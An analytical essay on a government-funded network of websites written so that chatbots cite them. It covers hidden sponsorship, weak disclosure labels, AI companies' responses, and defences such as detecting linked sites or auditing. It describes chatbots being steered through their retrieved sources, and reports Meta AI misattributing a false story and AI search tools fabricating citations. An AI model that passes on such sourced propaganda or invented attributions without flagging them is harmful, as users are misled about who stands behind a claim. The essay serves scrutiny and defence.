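Critics often object that the campaign's pages are written for machines. Drop Site News, in the opening republished by the Quincy Institute, wrote that the intended audience is "not even humans". Writing for machines isn't deceptive in itself. Website owners have written for search engines for decades, and a page with a clear question and answer is easier for people to read too. Hiding instructions to a chatbot in text that human visitors can't see would be much worse, but no published investigation has reported finding such text on the campaign's sites.

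A more serious complaint is that the pages imitate the signs of reliability that chatbots respond to. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, told Responsible Statecraft that language models favour concrete statistics and strong citations, and that the Hanover Institute's articles had both. She called the site "a perfect mimicry" of a credible American think tank. Parscale's sites also use footnotes, but a footnoted article can still be unfair, as FactSignal's article on famine is.

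A study by a company called Whitebox, described in Ynet News' *Ask ChatGPT about Israel*, concluded that ChatGPT's cautious tone can make biased or partial information seem more authoritative. Whitebox does not oppose the campaign's general approach, and suggested that Israel and its supporters address the moral, legal and humanitarian arguments in the sources that AI systems draw on.

Porath observes that many people take chatbots' answers as fact and use them to settle disputes. If an answer relies on Allyvia, readers get facts chosen by a government in a text with no apparent author. A press release from Israel's Foreign Ministry could contain the same facts, but readers would know to look for the other side.

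Holman's point about novelty is weaker. Before Israel hired Parscale, researchers already suspected Russia's Pravda network of writing for chatbots. And a method isn't wrong just because lobbyists haven't used it before.

### How the disclosure label gets lost

The Intercept pointed out that a chatbot user would have to ask for sources, open the link and scroll to the bottom of the page to see the disclosure label. That slightly overstates the difficulty, because some chatbots list sources without being asked and some pages have the label at the top.

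Still, few people are likely to open the page and notice the label. Suppose 1,000 people receive an answer that cites Allyvia. If one in ten opens the page and one in four of those notices the label, 25 people learn that Israel paid for it, and the rest see at most the name "Allyvia". These rates are invented, but the label would reach most users only if most of them opened the page and noticed it.

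A chatbot can solve this by naming the sponsor, as three of the five did when Drop Site asked about Paxpoint, but where it puts the warning matters. NPR asked Meta AI about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it, and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Wack said such a caveat is better than nothing, but doubted that it excuses repeating the story first. A note about Israel's funding at the end of a long answer would have the same problem.

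Clock Tower X could disclose Israel's role more clearly without waiting for AI companies. Thakker (2026), in *SCOOP*, described a newer Israeli-funded website, IsraelFact.com, whose disclaimer begins "Israel pays for this site". That is much easier to understand than a legal statement about distribution, and the site's name makes its subject obvious.

Because a chatbot may read only part of a page, the surest way to disclose a sponsor would be to name it in the claim, for example, "Israel's government, which funds this website, says that aid deliveries increased in May." A chatbot that retrieved the claim would then at least retrieve the disclosure too. But sponsors have a reason not to write this way, because readers would trust the claim less.

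### Four tests for any sponsor

Whether a campaign is manipulative shouldn't depend on what one thinks of Israel. The same four tests could apply to a campaign by Qatar, a drug company or a Palestinian advocacy group: whether users can see the campaign's source, whether its claims are accurate, whether it pretends to be independent, and whether it crowds out other sources through volume.

Visitors to Parscale's websites can see the source, but chatbot users often can't. AI companies share the blame, since Clock Tower X doesn't control what Perplexity or Copilot includes in an answer. But Clock Tower X set out to reach people through chatbots, so its openness should also be judged by what chatbot users see.

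Some of the campaign's articles are accurate, but enough are inaccurate to matter when judging whether it is manipulative. Serious omissions should count against a sponsor, as false statements do.

**Does the sponsor pretend to be independent?** This is the campaign's clearest failure. Cognitura, for example, calls itself a "research and education platform". The sites' names don't suggest a government, and a reader who found the same argument on FactSignal and Justorium could easily think two organisations had reached it separately. The label in the footer contradicts this impression but doesn't remove it, since most people look at a site's name first.

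The Hanover Institute defends the anonymity of its reports on its website, quoted by 404 Media, by saying that a finding should "stand or fall on its sources" and that the subject attracts harassment. These are decent reasons to withhold a researcher's name, but they don't justify an advertising contractor calling itself an institute.

There is no good evidence that this campaign has crowded out other sources. Even during the burst of Iran articles that Sludge described, other publishers were covering the war on a far larger scale. Crowding out is more plausible on narrow questions, where a chatbot might find FactSignal, Justorium and Compassion Pulse and treat them as three sources that agree.

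The invented organisations are a more serious problem than the search engine optimisation. If Israel's Foreign Ministry published the same articles on its own website, most of the case for manipulation would disappear. The articles would still contain errors and omissions, but a chatbot would cite the ministry, and its users would recognise the name.

### What the companies have said

Anthropic has given the most detailed response to the campaign. It told the Washington Examiner that it reviews low-quality sources shown to users and tries to make them rarer. In that statement, Anthropic made no commitment about Parscale's sites and didn't explain whether a tidy, footnoted and properly labelled site paid for by a government would count as "low-quality".

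*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study of propaganda in chatbot citations by the Washington think tank FDD, refers to a 2025 news report that Claude appeared to use the search engine Brave. Anthropic doesn't control Brave's rankings, but it can decide what Claude does with search results.

OpenAI did not respond to the Washington Examiner, and Google declined to comment. For *Israel/OPT*, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre had already written to OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, TikTok, Havas and Market Brew in October 2025 to ask how they prevent people from using AI tools to manipulate content. Only TikTok replied.

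The silence doesn't show that the companies were protecting Israel. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre also invited ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Perplexity, to respond to research on Russian disinformation. None responded, according to the centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*.

They were more forthcoming in August 2026, when NPR and NewsGuard published a test of false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran.

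| Company | On Israel's campaign | On NPR's test of foreign propaganda |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reviews cases in which users saw low-quality sources | Claude should note when claims are disputed or sources have a particular viewpoint |
| OpenAI | No reply to the Washington Examiner or the Resource Centre | Pointed to its rule that models should rely on reliable sources |
| Google | Declined to comment to the Examiner; Alphabet did not reply to the Resource Centre | Disagreed with the method and said it had updated some answers |
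| Microsoft | No statement reported | Bases answers on search results and encourages users to review the sources |
| Perplexity | Provides links so that people can read the originals | Not tested |
| Meta | No reply to the Resource Centre | Filters training data and trains its models for safety |

NPR's results were fairly encouraging. The researchers asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories. Half the questions were neutral, and half were worded as if the story were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and they left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

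The test says less about Parscale's websites, because it didn't include Israel and used only false stories, not selective ones.

NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. This finding is directly relevant to Anthropic's promise to review sources. The sources may have misled Claude, or Claude may have both cited them and failed to debunk the story because little else was available.

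After NPR shared with Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for those questions. Someone who rephrases one of them may still get a bad answer. The search engine DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag answers and fixes them continuously. This can work for obvious errors, but someone who doesn't know that Israel pays for Allyvia has no reason to flag the answer.

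### Do the companies' rules cover outside websites?

AI companies' usage policies mostly don't cover this kind of campaign, because they are rules for customers. OpenAI and Anthropic bar people from using their models for covert influence operations and can close the accounts of those who do, but ChatGPT can find Clock Tower X's websites even if the firm has no account.

Threat reports from AI companies tend to have the same focus. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed in August 2026. The operation's members disguised their location, logged in to ChatGPT and asked it to write social media posts. OpenAI could see this because it happened on its own service, but it has no comparable view of a contractor writing articles elsewhere.

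The policies could still apply if a contractor used a chatbot to write its pages. The software that flagged the Hanover Institute's articles as AI-written didn't identify which company's model Piro used. Piro could also argue that its work isn't covert, since it registered with the Justice Department.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, is more relevant to outside websites. The passage that OpenAI sent to NPR tells models to focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". This guidance could lead ChatGPT to reject an unsupported article, but it doesn't clearly tell ChatGPT to disclose who paid for a well-sourced one.

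Google's rules for web search come closest to covering the problem. Its spam policies forbid "scaled content abuse", or producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help people. The rule applies whether people or AI wrote the pages. The Hanover Institute's 124 reports in nine days plausibly break this rule. Parscale's sites are a less clear case, because they have published more slowly and Google would have to decide that their articles don't help readers.

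Google has also acted against networks of disguised websites. In 2024 it reported blocking more than a thousand sites from Google News and its Discover feed. The sites were run by Glassbridge, a group of companies that published pro-China material on what looked like independent news sites. DFRLab later found Glassbridge material in the web archive Common Crawl, so blocking a network from one service doesn't keep it out of training data.

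### What defences would cost

A chatbot could name a site's sponsor whenever it cites the site, as in "allyvia.org, funded by the State of Israel." This would be fairly easy to do for registered agents' pages, because they carry a label in a standard form and the Justice Department publishes the agents' names. YouTube has labelled government-funded news channels since 2018.

A system that relied on the legal label would cover only sponsors who obey the law. The Pravda network's pages have no such label, so they could look more trustworthy than Allyvia's. A label saying only "state-funded" would also put the BBC, which has editorial independence, in the same category as a government's advertising contractor.

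Chatbots would also have to cite their sources properly. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They’re All Bad at Citing News* found that the tools fabricated links and cited copied versions of articles. A label attached to allyvia.org wouldn't appear if a chatbot cited another website's copy of an Allyvia article, or if it made a claim without citing a source. NPR described research from Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews.

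When sources disagree, a chatbot could give more weight to independent ones, such as newspapers and universities, than to interested parties. But independent sources can still be wrong, and a government is the best source for its own position. AI companies may also have to pay independent publishers for their work.

Whoever chooses a chatbot's sources this way has a good deal of power. In August 2025, Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* compared Perplexity's ordinary website with the version on Truth Social, Trump's social network. Fox News was the most common or only source in the Truth Social version for all seven questions. The two versions gave mostly similar answers, so changing the sources doesn't always change what a chatbot concludes, but it does change where readers go to learn more.

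**Detecting linked sites.** A search system could recognise that FactSignal, Justorium and Allyvia have the same publisher and count them as one source. The campaign's lists of sister sites make this easy. Detecting covert networks takes more work, such as comparing internet addresses and page designs and looking for repeated text.

Even a good detector could make many mistakes. Suppose 100 of 100,000 websites belong to hidden networks, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 90 sites correctly and 999 wrongly, so only about one flag in 12 would be right. Some of the wrongly flagged sites might be small charities that happened to use the same web designer. A person would have to check each flagged site before the company acted.

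**Blocking domains** is quick and would stop a chatbot from citing a known site, but a sponsor can register another domain for a few dollars. IsraelFact seems to have started publishing in late August, about a week after Politico exposed the Hanover Institute, and had at least 119 articles by 22 September. The timing may be a coincidence, but it shows how quickly Israel can pay for another site. Blocking sites that disclose their sponsor would also give later sites a reason to hide theirs.

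Perplexity could publish a monthly audit of how many of its answers cited websites run by registered foreign agents, and for which countries. That would help show how often chatbot answers cite sites from Parscale's campaign, which the current evidence doesn't. Google told NPR that the questions NPR tested were "rare" and not representative of normal use. That may be true, but Google is much better placed than NPR to know what people normally ask.

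Audits would also help contractors see which methods work. Companies could reduce this risk by publishing totals a few months late and leaving out the exact questions, though independent researchers would then need private access to check the figures.

Users can partly protect themselves by asking a follow-up question. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots' answers usually improve when he asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. Someone reading about Israel could also ask who funds each source. This takes little effort, but it leaves the work to users, most of whom won't know they need to do it.

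### Who decides which governments people hear from?

A company that blocked Israel's websites but kept citing another government's disguised ones would be taking sides in a dispute, even if it only meant to remove propaganda. Blocking only the countries usually listed as hostile wouldn't solve this. NPR tested stories from Russia, China and Iran, which made sense for its purpose, but a filter for those three countries would miss Israel and every other American ally.

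Parscale defends his sites by saying that they match American policy. It would also be dangerous for AI companies to treat such agreement as a sign of reliability, because their chatbots would then favour the positions of the US government and its allies. This might suit companies that want government contracts or lighter regulation.

Judging sponsors by their conduct would be fairer. A chatbot could cite a government's material when the government's position is relevant, name the government in the same sentence, and look for independent evidence before accepting its claims. Companies could block only sites that conceal their sponsor or keep publishing fabricated claims, and let the owners appeal. Under this rule, Parscale's sites would probably remain available, but chatbots would have to attribute their arguments to Israel.

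Relying on search rankings alone wouldn't be neutral either, because rankings already determine which sources chatbots use and can favour sponsors who pay for optimisation. Few aid groups or local Palestinian organisations could afford Market Brew's software and a team of political consultants to use it.
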